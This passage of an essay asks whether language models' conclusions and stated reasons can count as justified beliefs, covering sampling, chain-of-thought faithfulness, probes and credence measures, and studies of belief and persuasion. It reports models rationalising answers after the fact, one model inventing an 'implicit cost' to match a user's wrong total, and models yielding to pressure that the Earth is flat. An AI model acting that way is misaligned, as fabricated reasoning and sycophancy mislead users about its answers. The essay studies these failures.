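# Whether an AI system's stated conclusions and reasons can count as justified beliefs

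## What a justified belief is, and how a language model comes to say something

Justification is a central notion in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds people have for what they believe. Roughly, a belief is justified when its holder has good enough grounds for it and holds it because of them. Philosophers developed this notion with human beings in mind, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce conclusions with supporting reasons on almost any subject. It is unsettled whether such a conclusion can be a justified belief of the system, and whether the reasons given for it can be the ones that justify it. Addressing these questions requires some vocabulary from epistemology and a fairly exact picture of how a model produces a sentence, because several of the disputes depend on details of that process.

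### Truth, belief, justification and knowledge

Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is true. A woman who reads in this week's timetable that her train leaves at 9:40 is justified in believing it, even if the operator changed the time overnight. A lucky guess would be true but unjustified. Knowledge requires at least a true belief. The traditional account also requires justification, but some philosophers dispute that requirement. One of their examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, is the chicken-sexer, who reliably sorts male chicks from female ones with no idea how. Perhaps the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male without being justified in believing it. So deciding whether language models have justified beliefs would not by itself settle whether they know anything.

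Propositional justification is having good enough reason to believe something, whether or not one believes it for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice has evidence that house prices will go up, so she has propositional justification for that claim even if she hasn't thought it through and has no opinion yet. Doxastic justification is believing something in a justified way, which usually requires believing it on the basis of the good reason. If Alice ignores her evidence and expects prices to rise because of her horoscope, her belief is unjustified even though she has good reasons for it. On the common view, doxastic justification is propositional justification plus the right link between belief and reason. *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Melis 2018) describes an opposing view, which does not explain doxastic justification in terms of propositional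 justification. For language models, most of the difficulty is with doxastic justification, because their training text contains good reasons for many claims, but it is harder to establish whether a model holds any of those claims because of those reasons.

The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Alice's horoscope belief has this relation to a bad reason but not to a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that philosophers generally treat basing as necessary but not sufficient for a justified belief. Most analyses require the reason to cause the belief, but an example of Alvin Plantinga's shows that causing it isn't enough. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia is one cause of that belief but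 not his reason for it. Philosophers disagree about what else basing requires.

A belief can also lose its justification. Information that removes or weakens a belief's justification is called a defeater. Suppose a traveller sees ten past four on the station clock and reasonably believes it. Then a porter mentions that the clock stopped last week. It might still be ten past four, but the clock no longer gives the traveller any reason to think so. If the porter had instead shown the traveller a working watch that read half past four, that would have been evidence against the belief itself.

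Epistemologists disagree about what justification can depend on. Internalists say it depends only on what is in the believer's mind or open to her reflection, so two people exactly alike in those respects would have justification for exactly the same beliefs. Externalists say it can also depend on facts she has no access to, such as how reliable her methods are. Amia Srinivasan gives an everyday case that favours externalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, though she can't point to anything he did. He is racist, and she had registered subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist and is justified in believing it. Laurence BonJour gives an older case against externalism, in which Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has any such power.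 BonJour denies that Norman's beliefs are justified.

In epistemology, "internal" means more than physically inside the thinker, so the word is easy to misapply to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pH of a thinker's blood counts as external, since it does not directly shape her perspective and she cannot discover it by reflection. A model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text, are likewise physically inside the machine. Whether they are internal in the internalists' sense depends on whether they amount to anything like a mental life, or on whether the model has some access to them.

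### How developers make a model, and how it answers

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large arithmetical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide its training into two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network on a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts each token from the ones before it. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on responses that people have ranked, to make the kinds of responses people prefer more likely.

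Mathematics and programming allow another kind of feedback, because a computer can check the answer. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that came out right. If the check covers only the final answer, bad working that happens to reach it gets the same reward as good working. This feedback is one form of posttraining, and Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from posttraining.

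The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model only predicts words because it was trained to predict them. Predicting the next word of a proof might take some grasp of the proof, and we have to study a trained model to find out whether it relies on such a grasp.

Once training is over, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Given a prompt, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

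$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the token with the highest score. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The first token's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. It can take the most probable one, or it can sample. To sample, it gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to that token's probability, draws a random number in the interval, and picks the token whose share contains the number. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.5 selects the first token and a draw of 0.7 selects the second. The decoder's choice joins the text, and the whole computation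 runs again for the next token.

The model computes the probabilities deterministically from the input, then samples from them at random. Suppose that after the words "391 is" a model assigns 0.9 to "not" and 0.1 to "prime". About one run in ten will then call the number prime, although the network performed the same computation up to that point in every run. The draw is only pseudo-random, because an algorithm generates it from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that the same seed under matched conditions reproduces the same text.

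Matching the conditions of two runs is complicated, because the same prompt can give different text even with sampling switched off. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of addition, so the probabilities shift a little with the traffic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts over 50 runs in four mid-sized open models. Roughly 90% of the probabilities it tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. The larger shifts came where several tokens each had a substantial probability, so a model that gives "not"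 a probability near 1 will write "not" whatever the traffic.

Many models also write a chain of thought, the working that precedes the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) credits many of the latest breakthroughs at the time to "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of thought before responding. The network generates this working token by token like any other text, and each token becomes input for the next. The working can therefore affect the verdict, though nothing guarantees that it does. For example, once "17 × 23 = 391" is in the text, it is part of the input from which the network computes the verdict. The working also qualifies the point about determinism, since the probability of the verdict is fixed only given both the prompt and the working so far. Two runs that sample different working can reach the verdict with different probabilities.

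### Three models and the number 391

Three models receive the question whether 391 is prime. All three answer: "391 is not prime, because 17 × 23 = 391."

The first, the factoring model, looks for factors in its working and then answers. It only needs to try primes below 20, because any composite number below 400 has a prime factor in that range. For 391, it gets a remainder with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then divides by 17 and gets exactly 23. For 397, it gets a remainder with every prime up to 19, so it correctly answers that 397 is prime.

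The second model, the early-verdict model, has "not prime" fixed as its answer before it writes any working, and it adds the multiplication afterwards. It may lean toward "not prime" for every odd three-digit number, a crude rule that gives the right answer about two times in three, since only 143 of the 450 such numbers are prime. A different network might have learned 17 × 23 = 391 from its training text and used it internally before producing a word. In that case the factors did produce the early verdict, even though the written working did not. This section assumes that the early-verdict model uses the crude rule.

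The third model, the agreeing model, writes that 391 is not prime because the user has already said so. If the user had said that 391 was prime, it would have written that instead, very likely with a reason for that too.

Real systems show something like each of these. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation, which is close to the difference between the factoring model and the early-verdict one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of both in five small open models. A simple classifier could predict a model's eventual answer from its activations just before the reasoning began, almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable behaviour. The classifier did clearly worse on logical deduction, where reasoning helped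 accuracy most, which suggests that those answers took shape during the reasoning.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gives an example of the agreeing model, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Maria buys five apples and then three more, at two dollars each, and the prompt includes a wrong total of 19. In its working, GPT-5.1 calculated 16, noted the user's 19, added 3 for an "implicit cost" and answered 19. The deference is visible only because the user's total was wrong. In the 391 example the user is right, so the agreeing model's answer looks like ordinary arithmetic.

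### Three claims in one "because"

When a model gives "because 17 × 23 = 391" as its reason for concluding that 391 is not prime, the reason involves three claims. The first is that the multiplication is correct. The second is that it supports the conclusion, since a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime. The third is that the model reached the conclusion because of this multiplication. A reader can check the first two by hand, but the sentence alone cannot establish the third, which is about how the model produced its answer.

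Each claim can hold while another fails, as a few variations on the sentence "391 is not prime, because…" bring out:

| Stated reason | What produced the verdict | True? | Supports the conclusion? | Why the model concluded it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 23 = 391 | Factors found in the working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17 × 23 = 391 | The user's say-so | Yes | Yes | No |
| 13 × 31 = 391 | A slip in multiplication (the product is 403) | No | It would, if true | Yes |
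| 391 is odd | A habit of calling odd numbers composite | Yes | No | Yes |

An explanation is faithful when its stated reasons are the ones that produced or sustain the conclusion. A rationalisation is a stated reason composed for a conclusion that the model reached in some other way. Whether an explanation is faithful does not depend on whether its reasons are correct. The explanation with the botched multiplication is faithful but false, while the agreeing model's rationalisation contains no arithmetic errors. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning written after the answer is already guaranteed does not change the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. It could still be faithful, as it would be in a model that had silently recalled the factors.

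Whether 17 × 23 = 391 is a good reason for a conclusion depends on whether it is true and supports that conclusion. It justifies a model's belief only if the model also holds the belief because of it, a relation epistemologists call basing. Three models can therefore give the same excellent reason and still differ in whether it justifies anything they believe.

When a model says that 391 is not prime, it has a justified belief only if the sentence expresses a belief. The model must be able to hold that belief for a reason, even though physical causes produced it. The belief must actually be based on a good reason, and if the model's stated reason is supposed to justify it, the belief must be based on that reason. Some theories require that a reliable process produced the belief. Others require that it fit the model's evidence, perhaps only evidence the model has access to. The belief's origin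 in training must not discredit it. And if justification means meeting one's duties as a believer, the model must be capable of responsibility for what it believes.

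## Whether a model's statements express beliefs

Something can carry information without believing it. A dictionary gives the meanings of words, and tracks in the snow can show that a fox went by, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use examples like these to make the distinction in *Are Language Models Rational?* A language model also carries information, so its correct answers alone don't establish that it has beliefs. What more it would need depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

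### What a belief is

On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays a particular role in the thinker's mind. The role matters because people also represent things they don't believe. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, a person who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine that she is without being mistaken, but she would be mistaken if she believed it. On this view, a model believes that 391 is not prime only if some state of the network represents that fact and the network uses the state as a belief, for example to answer a user who asks whether 391 will work as a prime in a cipher.

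On the dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to behave and reason as someone who believes it typically would. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of the view also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on learning that the belief was false. A model that believed that 391 is not prime would tend to say so in other words, leave 391 off a list of primes, and object when a user's program treated it as prime. The agreeing model from the previous section has few of these dispositions, because it would call 391 prime as soon as a user did. The early-verdict model has more of them. Its belief is badly founded because it rests on a crude rule about odd numbers, but people have badly founded beliefs too.

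Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They don't require any particular mechanism inside the system. A program that stored a prepared reply to every possible conversation could behave exactly like a believer, which would give an interpretationist a reason to credit it with beliefs. A representationalist would find only a list of replies inside it. Language models aren't such lists, but the disagreement affects whether researchers look for evidence in the network's activations or in what the model does.

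### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs in a model's internal workings. Offering people bets can reveal what they believe, but a model can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would value them if it could. However, researchers can read a network's activations and change them at will, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism by which the network represents a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses that representation to produce its output. They propose four criteria for such a mechanism: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A network can meet each of them to varying degrees.

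Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We credit models with beliefs partly to explain why they succeed at so many tasks, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable marks instead of correct ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after being trained on most of the good text on the internet. So even a network that met all four criteria might have beliefs without having justified ones.

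Coherence requires the marks to fit together. A network that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, give a rephrased sentence the same mark, and mark compound sentences as well as simple ones. Uniformity requires one way of reading the marks to work across subjects, so a method developed on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about numbers. Use requires the network to rely on the marks when it produces text. If researchers flip the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, a network that had been recommending an umbrella for a rainy walk should give worse advice, perhaps recommending a newspaper instead.

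Early attempts to find such marks used probes, which are separate small programs that read a network's activations and output what the network supposedly believes. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe for accuracy alone, and it did well on their sentences, none of which contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Burns and colleagues trained a probe to look for coherence. That method proved fragile too, probably because sentences can form a fairly consistent set by sharing a property other than truth, such as being believed by most Westerners.

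The evidence on uniformity was mildly negative. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. A network might therefore represent truth through several specific patterns rather than a general one. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a network would have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity largely for practical reasons, because researchers couldn't do much if they had to find a new pattern for every topic. That seems right, so a lack of uniformity is stronger evidence that we can't read a model's beliefs than that it has none.

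### Reading strength of belief from probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if researchers found a network's representations of the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever its other benefits. That standard doesn't seem to apply to the internal states of a network fresh from pretraining. Their function is to help predict text, and a false picture of the world could serve that function perfectly if it predicted the text well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pretraining has no beliefs. Posttraining can change this if the people who rate the model's answers reward truthful ones, because the internal states then acquire the function of being true. They concede that raters can only reward what they take to be true. Raters may also reward answers that agree with their own views.

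This argument depends heavily on what a system was optimised for. Natural selection shaped human brains to leave descendants, but we don't usually think a false belief is fine because it helps someone have children. Herrmann and Levinstein make the evolutionary comparison for a different purpose, but it suggests that a system's states can have their own standard, different from that of the process that built the system. If so, a system may not need posttraining for truth to have beliefs.

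If a model does have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues have a proposal for measuring how strong they are. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities it gives to every reply that assents, such as "yes" or "indeed". Call the sum $as(p)$, and let $ds(p)$ be the corresponding sum for replies that dissent. The model's credence in $p$, its degree of belief, is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

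Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime, and the model gives a total probability of 0.06 to replies that mean yes, 0.54 to replies that mean no, and 0.40 to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't answer that." Its credence that 391 is prime is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.54), or 0.1, which excludes the evasions. The calculation also excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that it is", because those describe the model's confidence, and researchers will want to check such descriptions against the credence.

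The formula allows a model's credences to be incoherent. The credence that 391 is not prime comes from a different question, and a model might score 0.7 on it. The two credences would then add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The formula should allow this, because we couldn't use a measure that guaranteed coherence to test whether a model was coherent.

A harder problem is that the formula uses the probabilities straight after the question, before the factoring model has tried dividing 391 by anything. The model's credence might be close to 0.5 then and close to 0 once it has written out the multiplication. A single number for what the model believes can't represent this change, so each credence has to be tied to a stage of the conversation. The formula also measures only what a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it will fail for a model that has learned to lie.

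### The dispute over whether models believe anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein made one of the fullest cases that models have beliefs. They went through the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argued confidently from research on the internal workings of neural networks that models satisfy the central conditions of each. Their case for belief was more tentative, because having beliefs and desires also involves stable dispositions to act on them, and they judged the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive.

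Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as saying that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. They reply that this inference is a mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A model might predict text by keeping track of what is true, much as people do although evolution selected them for reproduction. This reply defeats Shanahan's argument, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

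Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give a more detailed sceptical account in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each point is a token, each link carries the probability of moving from one token to the next given the text so far, and an answer is a path. In their view, a conclusion is just where a path ends, and nothing inside the system distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They list seven differences between human and machine judgment, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. On grounding, they note that a person hears the menace in "say that again and see what happens", while a model reading a transcript gets no tone of voice and may treat the sentence as neutral.

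The graph accurately describes the output but leaves out how the network computes the probabilities. One could also describe a chess program's games as paths between positions, and the description would be correct whether the program searched twenty moves ahead or chose its moves at random. The claim that nothing inside the network separates truth from falsehood therefore needs separate evidence from inside the network, which is what researchers use probes to look for. The point about grounding is more substantial, though it applies less to models that take images and sound as input. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could give a model's states the right connection to truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such a model still only receives processed data and doesn't explore anything.

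Other sceptics, such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that models lack them. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that she sees an animal. Everyone else can tell that it is a cricket bat. Most people judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally took it to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have belonged to a different language with different conventions. The intentions needn't be conscious, and can consist in connections between a speaker's concepts and her use of words.

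Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack even these intentions is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment, but that is true only of the list the network starts with. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, each layer then moves information from earlier words to later ones. The numbers for "bat" after "The vet released the" soon differ from those after "The cricketer raised his". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model trained from start to finish to predict tokens could only have beliefs about tokens, but this argument has the same difficulty as Shanahan's.

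Randomness gives a stronger reason to doubt that a model's statements express beliefs. When Sita chooses between ways of telling someone which train to take, all her options express the same thought, whereas a random draw can decide whether a model says that 391 is prime. A defender of belief can answer that the model has a high degree of belief that 391 is not prime but expresses it unreliably. That answer only redescribes the model's behavior unless the same degree of belief also explains other things the model does.

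Some philosophers deny that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions in this way. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, all Lucy knows of Peano is what she read on an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Models get their words from such a community too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers borrow a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very undemanding intention would be enough and see no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an undemanding general intention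 wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker means.

Their argument assumes that models lack the relevant attitudes, so it can't give someone who thinks models have beliefs an independent reason to change their mind. It does show that having beliefs isn't enough for a model's statements to express them. Even if the network contained a belief, a sentence it produced could fail to express that belief because nothing connected the two.

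Two philosophers have introduced terms for continuing the inquiry without settling this dispute. Schwitzgebel writes "belief*" for states of a model that resemble beliefs. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses "quasi-belief" for a state that makes a system interpretable as believing something, whether or not it really does. One can still ask whether good reasons support a quasi-belief and whether the model holds it because of them. If both were true, the model would have something with the structure of a justified belief, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether it is a belief.

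In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about five definitions of knowledge and about whether language models can know things. The two professions preferred different definitions, and respondents disagreed about when a model can be said to know something. Fierro and colleagues attribute the disagreement at least partly to the definitions. Most of the definitions include belief, and whether a model has beliefs also depends on how belief is defined. On their simplest definition, a model believes a claim when it is much more confident in it than in the alternatives. On a stricter one, it must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it. No person meets the stricter definition, since anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem.

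### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

Most of this debate took place with little evidence about whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder provided some evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

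Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain request, and the other twelve presented four levels of risk in three ways that are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected payoff. For example, the model might read that it should screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test, or that a bet would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. All three make "yes" the right answer when the probability is 20% or more.

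Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they related the probability $P_j$ of a "yes" to $z$ by

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the model says "yes" to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ reflects how sharply its answer depends on $z$. With made-up values of 4.4 for $\alpha_j$ and 2 for $\beta_j$, the model says "yes" with probability 0.18 when $z$ is 0.05, about 0.5 when $z$ is 0.1, and 0.84 when $z$ is 0.2. Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a stronger belief can never make "yes" less likely. Without restrictions of this kind, the exercise would be uninformative, because a single number with unlimited decimal places can encode any behaviour.

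They fitted the formula to some of the cases. On cases they had set aside, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the concordance, which measures how often the predictions rank two cases in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

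The tests on unfamiliar material give stronger evidence. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two ways of presenting the decision and predicted answers to the third, did the same with domains, or changed both at once. Predictions for the most capable models stayed highly accurate, with a ranking score close to 1, and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. (They accounted for less of the variation on Werewolf when $z$ came from the likelihood answers alone.) For weaker models, accuracy was significantly lower than in the original test. What Smolin and Wilder learned from a strong model's decisions about kidney patients therefore helped predict its bets on werewolves, as one would expect if the model were acting on a degree of belief.

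When the best models were asked for a probability, that answer alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined. The strongest model also switched to "yes" near the probability that each prompt specified, as instructed. Weaker models switched at different points for equivalent prompts and often accepted bets only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder still think that some degree of belief lies behind the weaker models' answers, though not one that the models hold as a probability. These results are evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that scale only makes text more fluent, at least as far as behaviour goes.

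Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs, and that single decisions are a narrow test. A fairly simple calculator would also pass this test. If it worked out a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared the score with a threshold, its decisions would be highly predictable from one hidden number. An interpretationist might reply that such a calculator has a very limited sort of belief, or that models differ from it because they do the same thing for so many subjects. A representationalist would want to know what in the network corresponds to $z$. Passing the test also doesn't require a good reason for the estimate. A model that consistently overestimated the risk for patients named Susan would have perfectly predictable but unjustified beliefs about them.

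### The network, the conversation and the persona

The claim that "the model" believes something is ambiguous about what holds the belief. It might be the trained network, whose weights are the same for every user, or the network in one conversation, where the earlier text affects everything that follows. It might also be a persona, the character that the network is presenting, such as a helpful assistant or a medieval monk. This ambiguity rarely arises with people, but one network can produce contradictory statements in different conversations at the same time.

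The justification for a model's belief depends on whether the belief belongs to a single conversation or to the network as a whole. If it belongs to a conversation, a lab report that a user pasted in at the start can be a reason for it. The network doesn't have that reason, because thousands of other conversations with it don't contain the report, so if the belief is the network's, the reasons for it have to be somewhere in the weights.

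Smolin and Wilder tested how much a conversation affects a model's answers. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate passages of reasoning about the case, and they asked for a probability five times after each passage. The passage typically explained about half of the variation among a model's 25 answers to a case, even though the network and the facts stayed the same. For example, a model might be fairly sure that Jamie was a werewolf after one passage and doubtful after another. If only the network mattered, answers that followed the same passage would have been no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

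They then checked whether the difference carried over to decisions. Using 20 passages per case, they predicted a model's decisions from its likelihood answers after the same passage and after a different one, and again predicted in the other direction too. Evidence from a different passage still had some predictive value, which suggests that conversations with one network tend to have similar beliefs. Evidence from the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes much better. It therefore seems reasonable to credit the network with settled opinions, such as that Paris is in France, and the conversation with opinions it reaches by reasoning. The factoring model's view of 391 would then belong to the conversation. The experiment didn't involve personas, so it doesn't show whether a character's beliefs are anything more than the network's predictions about what such a character would say.

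### Stability under challenge

A belief usually lasts until its holder gets a reason to give it up, and some beliefs are harder to shift than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved will readily change her belief about where the friend lives, but very little would persuade her that 2 + 2 = 5. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for core beliefs in language models, commitments that a model keeps even when it can't answer an objection, because so much else depends on them. They tried to persuade 16 models, eight available in October 2025 and eight in February 2026, that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

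The researchers offered no evidence for these claims. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model which only repeats its training data can't know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They ran each dialogue five times in fresh conversations. They counted a model as having given way if, in at least one run, it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

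Every model gave way at some point. The models from 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, often under social pressure alone. When asked to be "vulnerable" and put down its training data "like a shield", DeepSeek Reasoner agreed and said that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o described how the sun moves across a flat world "like a lamp". Some of the 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted social pressure but yielded to philosophical arguments about the limits of their knowledge, or to criticism of how they were arguing. Sokol and colleagues observe that the models held out only until they ran out of rebuttals. They say a person with core beliefs would be more likely to respond that the argument must be wrong somewhere.

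The design limits how much this establishes. A single failure in five runs was enough to count as giving way, so the results don't measure how often models do so. Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through the same dialogues. They also counted suspending judgment together with endorsing the falsehood, though these are different responses. A plea for friendship is no reason to think that the Earth is flat, but an argument that all of one's sources are unreliable is at least the kind of thing that could defeat a belief, like the porter's remark that the station clock has stopped. A model that suspends judgment in response to such an argument may be too easily persuaded, but it is responding to an apparent reason.

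Sokol and colleagues claim only that the models failed to treat these propositions as core, and losing a belief under pressure is compatible with having had it. Each of their dialogues also began with the model rejecting the false claim. After DeepSeek Reasoner had accepted a flat Earth in one conversation, it would still have said the Earth was round at the start of a new one. If any belief changed, it changed only within that conversation, and the network's belief stayed the same.

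### When a statement doesn't express a belief

People say things they don't believe when they act in a play, follow a script or tell a lie, and a model's output can similarly differ from its beliefs. If a user asks for a story in which a detective announces that 391 is prime, that line expresses the detective's belief, and the model could still correct the arithmetic if asked. A user might also instruct a model to answer "prime" to every question, in which case its answers wouldn't show what it believes. In both cases, the context usually makes it clear that the model isn't speaking for itself.

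Context is less useful for detecting pretence that the model doesn't announce. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to accept the false claims merely hypothetically, and they excluded replies that the models framed as hypothetical or accommodating. They acknowledge that a model could still have been playing along. GPT-4o's description of the flat world could follow from a new belief, or it could be a story built on a premise the user insisted on.

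Insincerity is the most difficult case, because a good liar's words and actions fit together. Under Hofweber's formula, the lie would count as a credence. Even the consistency that Smolin and Wilder measured could come from a model maintaining a false position across their prompts, although it is hard to see why a model would do so about kidney patients. Herrmann and Levinstein consider detecting deception one of the main reasons to look for beliefs inside the network. A model that wants to deceive does better with true beliefs, so its internal representations of what is true and false should remain accurate even when its statements are not. Sokol and colleagues propose a similar test for their own dialogues, which is to check whether the network's internal representation of the claim changes at the moment the model gives way. If the network still represented the Earth as round while the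 model wrote that it was flat, the statement would look like accommodation. If the representation changed too, that would be evidence of a new belief, even if the model had poor grounds for it.

The same test would be useful when a model's statement is true. The agreeing model writes that 391 is not prime and gives the factors. It would have written the opposite if the user had, so its statement expresses, at most, a belief about what the user thinks. Its network may well also contain an accurate belief about 391 that a different question would bring out.

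## Whether a belief with a physical cause can be held for a reason

Suppose a model believes that 391 is not prime. Electrical circuits carried out the arithmetic that produced the belief, and an engineer with enough time could explain every step in terms of voltages, without mentioning factors. The factors then seem to have played no part in producing the belief, and if so they can't justify it. Philosophers developed this argument about human brains long before language models existed, so anyone who uses it against models has to accept what it implies about people.

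### The argument from reason

Philosophers call this the argument from reason. It applies to any thinker whose beliefs have physical causes:

1. A belief is justified only if its holder believes it because of a good reason.
2. Physical causes fully explain the belief.
3. If physical causes fully explain a belief, its holder does not believe it because of a reason.
4. Therefore, the belief is not justified.

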